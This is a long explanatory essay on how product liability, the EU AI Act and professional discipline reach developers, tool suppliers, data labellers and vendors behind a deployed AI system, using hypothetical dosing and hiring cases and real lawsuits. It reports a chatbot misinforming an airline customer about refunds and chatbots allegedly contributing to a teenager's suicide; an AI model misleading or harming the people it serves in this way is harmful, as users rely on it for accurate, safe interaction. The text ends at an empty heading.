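# How the law reaches AI developers, tool vendors and subcontractors behind a deployed system

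## Who stands behind an AI system, and what it takes to hold them responsible

Several firms usually share the work of building an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and the person it harms has usually dealt with none of them. A patient or job applicant knows the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a clinic or an employer. The *upstream contributors* are everyone who supplied a model, a tool, data, a service or labour to the system but has no dealings with the *harmed party*, the person who suffers the loss. Public databases have recorded more than 9,000 incidents of harm from AI since 2016. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on such records, which found that the victims are often third parties rather than users.

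Product liability, the European Union's AI Act and professional discipline are each a way to hold someone responsible for such a loss, but they reach different people.

### The chain

Software vendors used to buy components and ship a finished product. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) describe in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* how vendors now often connect services that other firms continue to run, with data passing between those firms each time someone uses the product. Each firm keeps control of the service it runs, so typically no one controls the whole system.

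At the far end of the supply chain, data subcontractors collect, clean and label the examples a model learns from. Cobbe and colleagues note that AI companies often outsource this work to low-paid, insecure workers in the Global South, through labelling firms such as Sama or through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. A labeller controls the labels and knows the job's instructions, but probably knows little about the eventual product.

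The *model developer* trains a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many different systems. Customers typically reach the model over the internet, through an interface the developer controls, on standard terms and with few checks on who they are or what they intend. As Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the developer therefore knows the model's limits and its known ways of failing, but not how people will use it. A *tool supplier* runs a service that the system consults as it works, such as a reference database. It knows its own data but may see nothing of the system except the queries it receives. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that model developers cannot fully anticipate the risks that appear only when someone combines a model with particular tools in a particular setting.

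The *system vendor* picks the model and tools, combines them, adapts them to the job and sells the finished system to the deployer. Reed and colleagues observe that these vendors are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers they buy from, yet they customise the system for the settings where harm occurs. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, warns that small firms selling directly to customers may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk in what they sell. The deployer understands the use better than anyone and decides how closely its staff check the output. But each firm sees only a step or two along the chain, so a deployer may never hear of a weakness that the developer has already found.

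### Two cases

In the clinic case, a doctor signs a prescription drafted by an AI dosing assistant, and the dose injures the patient. A small vendor in the EU built the assistant on a model that it accesses over the internet from a developer outside the EU. The assistant calls an outside tool to check for dangerous drug interactions, and a subcontractor labelled the assistant's training data. Such chains are common. Brown describes one in which the maker of a lung X-ray tool buys a voice recognition model from another company, builds it into the tool and sells the result to a hospital.

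In the hiring case, a similar chain stands behind a system that screens job applications for an employer. The system wrongly rejects an applicant, who loses the income from the job but suffers no physical or psychological injury. That difference matters because some rules compensate only certain kinds of loss.

The harmed party in each case knows the outcome and does not know the cause. Any of these faults, alone or together, could lie behind it:

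| Contributor | Possible fault in the clinic case | Possible fault in the hiring case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data subcontractor | Workers label doses for kidney patients incorrectly | Workers mark career breaks as poor performance |
| Model developer | The model confuses micrograms with milligrams | The model misreads foreign degree titles |
| Tool supplier | The interaction database lacks a recent warning | A licence-checking tool lists a valid licence as expired |
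| System vendor | Nobody tests the assistant on kidney patients | Nobody tests the cut-off score for rejection |
| Deployer | The clinic leaves doctors no time to check drafts | The employer sends out rejections unread |

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to call any one of them morally responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) sets out the four levels at which she found the problem. No one person in a software company makes all the development decisions. Separate groups of engineers write separate modules, and some modules come from outside the company. The finished program may depend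 on other programs that are themselves unreliable. Hardware can also fail, and investigators can struggle to tell a hardware failure from a fault in the code. Cooper and colleagues add that machine learning makes the problem recursive, because a vendor may start from a trained model that many people have already worked on.

The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a badly designed interface and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Any one of these lapses might not have killed anyone on its own.

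Many of the people involved with the Therac-25 could have acted differently, as the encyclopedia stresses, so it would be wrong to conclude that nobody was responsible. The hard part is working out who should answer and make amends. The clinic case would involve no fault if every firm had tested with care, the doctor had read the draft closely and the patient had reacted to the drug in a way that medicine had never recorded. The patient would still have a loss, which a society may choose to cover through insurance or a public fund, but an inquiry into fault would rightly find none. In a many-hands case there are faults, but they are scattered and each looks small beside the injury.

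One excuse is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, answers that if this excuse clears one person, it clears each of the others too, leaving no one responsible. The usual solution is to adjust the test of causation so that an act still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary to the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. If the subcontractor's bad labels and the model's error over units would each have produced the overdose alone, neither the subcontractor nor the developer can escape responsibility by blaming the other.

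The other excuse applies only to statistical systems. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can describe any missed cancer as one of the unavoidable errors they predicted, even if a careless modelling choice caused it. Predicting the error rate does not settle whether somebody should have lowered it or told the clinic where the errors cluster.

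Thompson advises describing the outcome narrowly. "Who caused the injury?" may have no single answer, but "Who released the assistant without testing it on kidney patients?" probably has one. He concedes that the individual faults together can still fall short of the harm, which is one reason to hold organisations liable as well as people. But he objects to holding *only* organisations responsible, because all their members are then equally to blame or equally excused. Product liability and the AI Act fall mainly on organisations, while professional discipline falls on individuals, so choosing between them raises the same issue.

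### Five conditions for reaching a contributor

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, distinguishes *responsibility*, which is contributing to an outcome, from *accountability*, which is being required to answer or suffer sanctions for it. The law holds a responsible contributor accountable only if five conditions are all met.

1. A rule places a duty on the contributor. A labelling firm may have worked carelessly and still owe nothing to anyone except its customer.
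2. Somebody can identify the contributor. The patient sees the clinic's name and perhaps the vendor's. Companies volunteer little: of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to American securities filings, the companies involved had themselves reported fewer than 2%.
3. Somebody can prove the contributor's part. When one company supplies data, another trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth deploys it, each one's share of the causation is hard to establish, as *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) notes. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain part of the reason: once a firm has adapted a general-purpose model, nobody can cleanly separate the result into its original components, so courts must trace each modification, which makes litigation longer and dearer.
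4. A court or authority has power over the contributor. The developer in the clinic case is outside the EU, and the labellers may be in a third country. Cobbe and colleagues argue that companies spread production across borders partly to lower their legal risk.
5. Somebody can collect the payment or enforce the sanction. A judgment against a bankrupt vendor is worth very little.

The third condition varies with the type of proceeding. A court needs a causal link between the contributor and the injury to award damages, but an authority that fines a firm for skipping a required test may need to prove only that the firm skipped it.

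A party that meets one of the conditions may fail another. A small EU vendor is easy to name and sue but may have no money. A large developer abroad can probably pay, but a claimant must first bring it before a court and prove its part in the harm.

### Direct and indirect reach

*Direct reach* means that the harmed party or an authority acts against the contributor itself. *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* may be a current example. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) presents the case as a test of applying existing law after the fact to breaches by models and agents that a company operates.

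*Indirect reach* means that the deployer pays the harmed party and then recovers some or all of the money from the contributor, a right that lawyers call recourse. The patient sues the clinic, the clinic seeks recovery from the vendor, and the vendor seeks it from the model developer. Each step must satisfy the five conditions again, usually with a contract as the source of the duty. Recourse often fails here because AI service providers commonly disclaim liability in their terms, and a small customer must accept those terms or go without the service. Indirect reach also depends on someone having first paid the harmed party. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that contracts allocate losses between firms but do not compensate the person harmed. An applicant who cannot win against the employer therefore gains nothing from the employer's contract with its vendor,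 however strong that contract is.

A fully compensated patient may not care which firm pays, but future patients should. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the economic analysis of accident law to argue that when several parties could each reduce a harm, a party that faces no liability tends to spend too little on prevention. If the clinic bears the whole loss, the firm that could have corrected the labels has no financial reason to do so.

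### Three regimes

Under product liability, the harmed party can sue the maker of a defective product for money without having to prove that the maker was careless. The EU has rewritten its rules in the Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive's recitals treat developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers, as the legal news service DataGuidance (2024) reported. The harmed party can also sue the maker of a defective component and, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or EU representative, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. This makes the regime promising for the injured patient, but it offers the rejected applicant almost nothing, because the directive covers only injury, property damage and loss of data,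 along with any earnings lost as a result of these.

National market surveillance authorities, and the European Commission for general-purpose models, enforce the AI Act. Its duties fall mainly on *providers*, roughly the firms that put a system or model on the market under their own name, and on deployers. These authorities can order corrections, take a system off the market and impose fines, but they cannot award damages to the harmed party. The Act applies to providers who place systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are established, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also counts breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights as "serious incidents", so a discriminatory rejection can matter under the Act even if nobody was hurt. The Act is weaker for now because the amending regulation, in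 force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk systems, the uses that the Act regulates most closely. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, puts the delay at 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for AI in regulated products. The listed uses include employment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

In professional discipline, the body that licenses a profession acts against a member, often after a complaint. It can warn the member, restrict or suspend their practice, or take away their licence, but the patient ordinarily receives no compensation from the process. Individuals in other regulated fields can face something similar. Reed and colleagues point out that employees sometimes answer directly to a regulator as well as to their employer, and that British financial regulation makes this explicit for senior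 managers. In the clinic case, discipline reaches the doctor who signed. This fits a pattern that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* criticises, in which the human who approves the last step is exposed while the designer of the layer that caused the error is not. In the hiring case, there may be nobody to discipline, because a recruiter usually needs no professional licence.

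## Finding out who contributed to the harm

A lawsuit, a regulator's order and a disciplinary complaint all have to name somebody. The labelling firm in the clinic case may well owe a duty, but that doesn't help the patient if nobody can identify the firm. Naming a contributor is also separate from proving its part in the harm. An expert might show that the training labels for kidney patients were wrong without learning who applied them, or the vendor might list all its suppliers without anyone knowing which of them made the mistake.

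### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which a firm cannot see its own supply chain. This point is often only a step or two away. The clinic knows the vendor and may know whose model the vendor uses, but it has probably never heard of the labelling firm.

The horizon also limits a firm's view of whom it may have to answer to. Cobbe and colleagues point out that without knowing this, a firm does not know what records to keep.

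Finding out who contributed to a harm is a separate problem from understanding how the model works. Researchers could discover why the model confuses micrograms with milligrams, and the patient would still not know who supplied the drug interaction database. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) makes a similar point about open-weight models, whose developers publish the model's internal parameters. An auditor can inspect such a model closely and still learn nothing about the services that other firms have connected to it.

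Even a complete list of names may not reveal who created the risk. Reed and colleagues note that a supplier may keep what it knows confidential, or may not realise that it has created a risk.

### How a name gets lost

System vendors often buy access to a model from a cloud company that did not make it. Amazon and Microsoft both sell access to other developers' models alongside their own. The vendor presumably knows which model it chose, but its contract may be with the reseller, and its customers may not see the name of the reseller or the developer. Some vendors put their own brand on what they buy. Cobbe and colleagues mention exam-monitoring software for universities that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. A student the software wrongly flags would know the university and perhaps the software company, but would have little reason to think Amazon was involved.

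Outsiders can recover some of these links. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract relationships between about 9,700 organisations from news reports, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026. In one entry, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's Azure cloud. When the researchers checked 50 random entries by hand, 45 were right in every respect they tested, and most of the other five had sources they could no longer check. But their search started from 36 large model providers, and public documents omit private deals, so I would be surprised if the results included a small medical vendor's cloud contract.

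A tool can also go unnoticed because the system calls it only at run time. According to Cobbe and colleagues, a chain may differ each time it runs, since one service's output can determine where the data goes next. In their example, a service that detects a face in a video triggers a separate service that identifies the person. Neumann and Singh expect AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal, to make chains even less predictable, because an agent may search for and choose a tool as it works. *No One to Blame* (2026) adds that agents can start other agents, so the chain grows faster than any one firm can trace it.

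Suppose the dosing assistant could use either of two drug-interaction databases and nobody logged which one it used. Even the vendor could not tell the patient which supplier to pursue. A log would show which tools the assistant called directly, but not where those tools get their own data.

Data work is even harder to trace. The biggest labelling firms are publicly known, and the map by Cen and colleagues shows Scale AI preparing or labelling data for OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. But someone who knows that Scale AI worked for a developer still can't tell from that who labelled a particular batch, or whether the firm passed some of the work on.

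AI developers publish little that would help identify who contributed to a harm. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose, including their main data sources and their instructions to data workers. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the 2025 index used revised questions and covered additional companies. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. But IBM scored 95, so this much secrecy is not technically necessary.

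A harmed party in the EU can use data protection law to identify some of the companies behind the deployer. The law lets people ask who has received their personal data, and the EU's Court of Justice has confirmed their right to know the recipients' identities. The patient might learn that prescription details went to the model developer and the tool supplier. But Cobbe and colleagues warn that a company that does not know the identities can give categories of recipient instead. The labelling firm would not be listed if it handled only training data and never the patient's records. EU law also gives distributors a duty to name their suppliers, allows courts to order disclosure, and provides for written agreements between AI suppliers and providers.

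### Working backwards from the system

Without the contributors' names, an expert might try to identify them by working backwards from the system itself. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to expect this to be difficult. It models a supply chain as a directed graph, in which each point is a model or dataset and each arrow runs from a component to something a firm built from it. Components that a firm cannot see can interact without its knowledge.

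For example, a vendor might buy a model and adapt it using a dataset it also bought, unaware that the dataset overlaps with the model's original training data. The adapted model could then be overconfident about the overlapping cases, and the vendor would have no reason to check. Testing the finished model may not reveal the overlap, because different combinations of data and training can produce the same behaviour.

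The paper also examines what happens to explanations as firms pass them down the chain. Its example is a hiring tool that relies on other companies' services to process CVs and recommendation letters. The explanations estimate how far a candidate's score would move if one input, such as years of experience, changed slightly. Each firm can make this estimate only for its own model, so the last firm has to combine its estimate with those it receives from its suppliers. Every estimate contains some error, and the errors compound. For a straight chain of *d* models, the expected squared error in the final explanation is at most

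C^(d−1) × E + K × (1 + C + C² + … + C^(d−2))

E is the expected squared error in the explanation at the top of the chain. C and K are constants that depend on how noisy the estimates are and how sharply the models respond to their inputs. If C were 2, a chain of four models could multiply the original error by eight and add new error.

Hopkins and colleagues then ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, comparing the combined explanations with ones computed with access to the whole chain. The two sets pointed in increasingly different directions as the chains grew longer and as each model drew on more suppliers. Applicants who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more about themselves to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

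These were toy models, and the result covers only one family of explanation methods. But the set-up also assumes that every supplier provides an explanation, and a real employer may get none. A bad explanation deprives the rejected applicant of a clue. If the explanation correctly put the weight on a foreign degree title, it would at least suggest looking at whichever model read the title.

A developer's early choices can have effects that are just as hard to trace. Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds, with the photograph's background standing in for a trait such as race or sex. They first trained base models under fairness constraints of varying strength, then adapted them under a second set of constraints, as a downstream firm would. The stronger the original constraint, the more accuracy the downstream firm had to give up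 to meet its own fairness goal, even though the adapted models did not necessarily inherit the original constraint.

So a vendor could test for the developer's setting, find no sign of it and wrongly conclude that the developer's choice had no effect. The researchers could see the effect only by looking at accuracy and fairness together. Their experiment used bird photographs, so the result may not apply to job applications, and a design choice that causes problems for the next firm is not necessarily a fault. Still, I take the experiment as a warning against clearing a developer based on one test.

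Some firms also train their models on the output of other companies' models. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that this output carries no mark showing which company's model produced it. Watermarks might help, but the paper describes them as an open problem.

### Upstream suppliers in the incident records

Nobody knows how often upstream contributors play a part in AI harms. Allmendinger and colleagues offer a partial count in a study of whether companies warn their investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later cause. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases. They then used a language model to identify the organisations that had provided or deployed each system, based on the incident record and the articles it cited. The model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents.

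The researchers matched 1,901 incidents to securities filings. Each involved a company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that had filings from before and after the event. Their main analysis excludes companies that supplied only a component, such as the general-purpose model inside another firm's product. When they added those companies as a check, they gained only 53 more incidents, mostly through Alphabet (11), Meta (10), Amazon (7) and Nvidia (6). They could not test another 23 links, usually because they had not coded the supplier's filings.

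This shows that the public record contains few links to SEC-registered component suppliers, but such suppliers may contribute to harm more often than those links suggest. One reason is that the 53 are only the *additional* incidents. If a case was already in the set because of its deployer, finding a registered model developer behind it would not raise the total.

The databases also depend on press reports, and a journalist may know no more about the supply chain than the deployer does. The set leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which supplies models to many other firms and is linked in the records to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

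In the study's category for malicious actors and misuse, which includes scams and disinformation, 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents (45%) have no identified provider or deployer. If the public record often does not show whose system a scammer used, it is unlikely to show who labelled the data.

### Winning without the supplier's name

Sometimes a claimant can win without tracing everyone who contributed to the harm. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. Moffatt was told that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the website ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest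 and fees.

The tribunal's decision named no chatbot supplier. It noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of the chatbot, and *A Word of Caution*, a commentary from the law firm McMillan, observes that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Air Canada may have built it in-house, so the case is not evidence that a supplier escaped liability.

Moffatt did not need to identify the chatbot's supplier because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation by the airline. The claim required a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. The duty came from the relationship between a business and its customer. A screenshot proved what the chatbot had said, and the ticket prices helped prove the loss. The tribunal held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate,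 without asking who had built the chatbot or how.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. *No One to Blame* describes how firms can pass blame to one another at each boundary between organisations, but Air Canada tried to shift the blame without saying who should bear it instead.

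With more money at stake, the airline might have defended itself better. *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?* (2024), another law firm commentary, suggests that the airline could have brought any outside chatbot company into the case and asked it to contribute. Moffatt could then have tried to sue that company too, but he had no contract with it, and courts in Ontario had not decided whether a chatbot company owes a duty to its customers' customers. National Magazine also identified whether that duty exists as the big unanswered question.

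Moffatt's route is much less certain in the other two cases. The job applicant has bought nothing from the employer, so the tribunal's reasoning about a business and its customer does not directly apply. The patient has a relationship with the clinic and can sue it alone, but an ordinary negligence claim would still require proof of carelessness. If the clinic chose the assistant sensibly and the doctor checked the draft properly, that claim fails, and the patient has to find someone further up the supply chain to sue.

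## Suing a maker the victim never dealt with: component suppliers in American law

For much of the nineteenth century, a patient hurt by the mistake of a supplier they had no contract with would have had no claim against that supplier. English and American judges generally let only the parties to a contract sue over careless work under it. Lawyers call the relationship between those parties *privity*. American courts no longer require privity when someone is physically injured, but they still apply special rules to a firm that makes only one part of a product. Those rules come from cases about cars, chemicals and medicines, and judges have barely begun to apply them to AI.

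### From the mail coach to the motor car

In the English case *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), Wright had a contract with the Postmaster-General to supply mail coaches and keep them in repair. A different contractor provided the horses and hired Winterbottom to drive. The coach broke down, and the accident left Winterbottom lame. He sued Wright and lost, because Wright had promised the repairs only to the Postmaster-General. One of the judges, Baron Alderson, warned that if the court let someone outside the contract sue, it would have no reason to refuse others even further removed.

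The patient in the clinic case is in Winterbottom's position. The model developer has a contract with the vendor, and the vendor has one with the clinic, but neither has promised the patient anything.

American judges allowed some exceptions, mostly for inherently dangerous goods such as poisons. *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916) went much further. Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer. The wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, and the car collapsed and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer and apparently did not know that the wood was bad, but there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, held that Buick owed MacPherson a duty of care even though they had no contract. He reasoned that a manufacturer has this duty if its product is reasonably certain to put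 people in danger when carelessly made, and if it knows that someone other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again.

So Buick was liable for a wheel it had not made. By the same reasoning, a system vendor cannot excuse itself by saying it bought its model from a reputable developer. The vendor does have one better argument than Buick had. An inspector could have found the bad spokes, but Hopkins and colleagues explain that tests of a finished AI system can miss a fault in one of its components.

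MacPherson had not sued the company that made the wheel, and Cardozo left open whether he could have. A component maker's carelessness usually does harm only if the manufacturer also fails to inspect, so Cardozo thought the carelessness might be too remote from the injury. Later courts did hold component makers liable, though sometimes reluctantly. In *Goldberg v. Kollsman Instrument Corp.* (1963), a case about a fatal airliner crash, the New York court that had decided *MacPherson* let a warranty claim proceed against the aircraft's builder, Lockheed, but not against the maker of the altimeter. The majority thought Lockheed's liability protected passengers well enough. The assembler's liability protects victims much less if the assembler is a small software vendor with no money.

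### When a component maker is liable

By the 1960s American courts were also adopting strict liability for defective products, which requires no proof of carelessness. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises the law in works called Restatements. Courts often follow them, but a Restatement has no force in a state until its courts adopt it. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) deals with component makers. A business that supplies a component is liable for harm from the finished product in either of these situations:

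- The component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm.
- The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

A firm that sells a sound component and stays out of the design is therefore not liable, even if its customer uses the component foolishly. The Restatement calls it unjust and inefficient to make suppliers scrutinise products they had no role in developing. One of its examples is sand, which cannot have a defective design. If sand is wrong for the job, whoever chose to use it is at fault.

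A model developer would want courts to treat its model as a raw material, like sand. It would argue that the model can do thousands of tasks and that the vendor chose to use it for dosing. This argument is strong if the vendor's own instructions or training data made the model confuse micrograms with milligrams, but weak if the model makes the same mistake in every product that handles measurements.

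Even then, the patient has to show that the confusion is a *defect*. Under the Restatement, a product can be defective in three ways: it departs from its intended design, a reasonable alternative design would have made it safer, or its instructions or warnings are inadequate. The model probably matches its intended design despite the confusion. A design claim needs evidence of a feasible alternative, such as extra training on units, that would have prevented the overdose. A warning claim looks easier. If the developer knew about the confusion and did not tell the vendor, the patient has to prove that a proper warning would have prevented the injury, but not that a better model was feasible.

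*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further, usually on examples from one field. If a vendor does this on its own with the developer's standard tools, the developer has supplied little more than a component. According to the Restatement's commentary, neither giving technical advice about a component nor building one to the customer's specification amounts by itself to substantial participation. But if the developer's engineers help design the assistant, choose the dosing examples and agree that the software needs no separate check on units, the developer could be liable for a defect that the integration created, even if the original model was sound.

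Custom work also makes it easier to argue that the model itself is defective. A developer that has tuned a model for dosing can hardly say it never expected anyone to rely on the model for doses.

The other suppliers in the chain are harder to hold liable, because strict liability applies to products. American courts ordinarily treat labour such as a labelling firm's as a service, so the patient would have to prove carelessness. The tool supplier sells information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom guide strictly liable after two readers ate poisonous mushrooms. But the court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products and which it compared to a compass. A drug-interaction database that software consults automatically seems closer to a chart than to a book, though a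 court could disagree.

### Three ways to warn somebody else

American law has three doctrines that can excuse a remote supplier from a duty to warn the person who is injured. Each doctrine relies on a different person's knowledge.

Under the *bulk supplier* doctrine, a company that sells a chemical by the tankload can meet its duty to warn by warning the buyer, provided it can reasonably expect the buyer to pass the warning on. This is because the supplier has no package on which to print a warning, and the buyer may turn the chemical into many different products.

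Under the *sophisticated user* doctrine, a supplier need not warn people who already know of the danger or should know of it from their training. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), an air-conditioning technician blamed his lung disease on the gas that a refrigerant gives off when heated. California's Supreme Court ruled against him because trained technicians could be expected to know the risk.

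The *learned intermediary* doctrine comes from medicine. The manufacturer of a prescription drug can usually meet its duty to the patient by adequately warning the doctor, because the doctor weighs the risks and decides what to prescribe. The Restatement makes an exception if the manufacturer has reason to know that no health professional will be able to do this, as in some mass vaccination programmes.

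If the clinic case happened in the United States, the vendor would be the party most likely to invoke the learned intermediary doctrine, because it sells to the clinic and a doctor reads every draft before the patient receives anything. Whether the doctrine applies is uncertain, since a doctor prescribes the drug and not the software that suggested the dose. But the rationale fits fairly well, because the doctor can act on a warning about the assistant and the patient probably never sees the assistant.

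If the doctrine does apply, a specific warning to the doctor could defeat the patient's failure-to-warn claim against the vendor. For example, the vendor could warn that the assistant sometimes writes milligrams for micrograms, so the doctor knows to check the units. A notice that the assistant "may make mistakes" is too general to help the doctor find an error. If the claim against the vendor fails, the patient would have to seek compensation from the doctor and the clinic.

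Even if the warning was inadequate, the patient must show that a better one would have changed what the doctor did. If the clinic leaves its doctors no time to check drafts, the vendor can argue that this doctor would have signed the draft anyway. The patient's lawyer could reply that the vendor sold the assistant to save doctors time and should have expected them to check drafts hurriedly.

The model developer has no contact with the doctor, so it would probably argue that it is a bulk supplier, which sells one model to many businesses and cannot write a warning for each of their customers' patients. But this defense requires that the developer had good reason to rely on the vendor to pass on warnings, and the vendor may lack the developer's technical skill. The sophisticated user doctrine fits poorly, because a doctor can know about drugs without knowing how a language model fails.

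All three doctrines concern warnings, so a developer that warned everyone about the confusion over units could still be liable for the design if a reasonable alternative would have made the model safer.

None of this helps the rejected applicant much, because American product liability compensates people for injury and property damage, and the applicant has lost only wages. Discrimination law is more useful to the applicant, who can argue, for example, that the vendor acted as the employer's agent.

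### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered how the component rule might apply to a language model. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14, in February 2024, after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app from the start-up Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the start-up, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Google objected that it had neither made nor distributed the app. The court refused to dismiss most of the claims.

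The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service and therefore outside product liability. The court accepted that ideas, words and images are generally not products. But Garcia had complained about the app's design as well as what the chatbots wrote. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and had chatbots imitate human mannerisms. The court held that the app was a product to the extent that her claims arose from defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions within it.

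That distinction would affect how the injured patient framed a claim. The vendor could argue that a wrong dose is information because it is text. The patient would do better to allege that the assistant had no check on units and no upper limit on doses.

The claim against Google depended on the company's unusual history with Character.AI's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas. According to Garcia's complaint, the two had built a language model called LaMDA at Google, but Google refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They started work on their own company before leaving in November 2021, and the model behind Character.AI was "invented and initially built at Google". In 2023 Google began supplying the start-up with cloud computing and specialised chips in exchange for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal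 that gave it a licence to the start-up's model, and it rehired both founders.

The court applied both parts of the component-parts rule. It said Google would not be a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. That should reassure developers who publish their methods, though it does not settle whether a developer is a component supplier when someone downloads its actual model and builds it into a product. But Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and the court found this sufficient. She alleged that the defect was the model's human-like character, which she said led her son to read too much into its words.

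The court's reasoning on substantial participation is less convincing. It relied on allegations that Google's cloud and chips were necessary to build and run the app. But a model's need for computing power is little evidence of who designed the product around it. The court itself cited *Bearint v. Johnson Controls*, an earlier Florida case in which a seat maker had designed seats with the carmaker Saturn and still had not substantially participated in integrating them into the car. If joint design was not enough there, it is hard to see why renting out chips should be enough here.

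Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting the start-up's wrongdoing. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it, and routine business services do not count. The court inferred knowledge from allegations about internal Google reports on the dangers of LaMDA. It distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court considered services that Twitter offered to the general public, because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies. The developer in the clinic case sells access on standard terms, so it looks more like Twitter.

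The negligence claim survived too. Under Florida law, a business that creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control it, owes them a duty to take precautions, even if they are not its customers. All the defendants had also argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred the whole case, but the court was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

### How the case ended

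The ruling never reached an appeal court. The trial court refused in July 2025 to certify it for an early appeal, according to National Law Review, and the parties settled in January 2026. The settlement covered Google and the two founders as well as the company, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, and the defendants settled four other cases at the same time. Dawn reported that the lawsuits came from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the terms were secret. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

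A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss must assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decide only whether those facts would plausibly make the defendant liable. Garcia therefore never had to prove that Google contributed anything to the model. A Google spokesperson denied that it had, telling Law360 that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). No jury weighed the evidence, and one trial court's reading of Florida law does not bind other courts.

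The ruling did help Garcia in practice. A claimant who survives a motion to dismiss can usually demand the defendant's internal documents, which can reveal otherwise secret details of who contributed what. The prospect of handing them over also gives a supplier a reason to settle. But Google's settlement does not show that it would have lost, and the terms, including how much it paid, are secret.

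Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* reads the ruling broadly, warning that cloud providers, chip suppliers and developers of general-purpose models might all face claims, depending on how essential their technology is to the harmful function. That reading seems too broad for an ordinary supplier. Google was allegedly the source of the model, the former employer of the people who built the app and a provider of customised services, but few developers have all those ties to a customer.

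### The lawsuits of 2026

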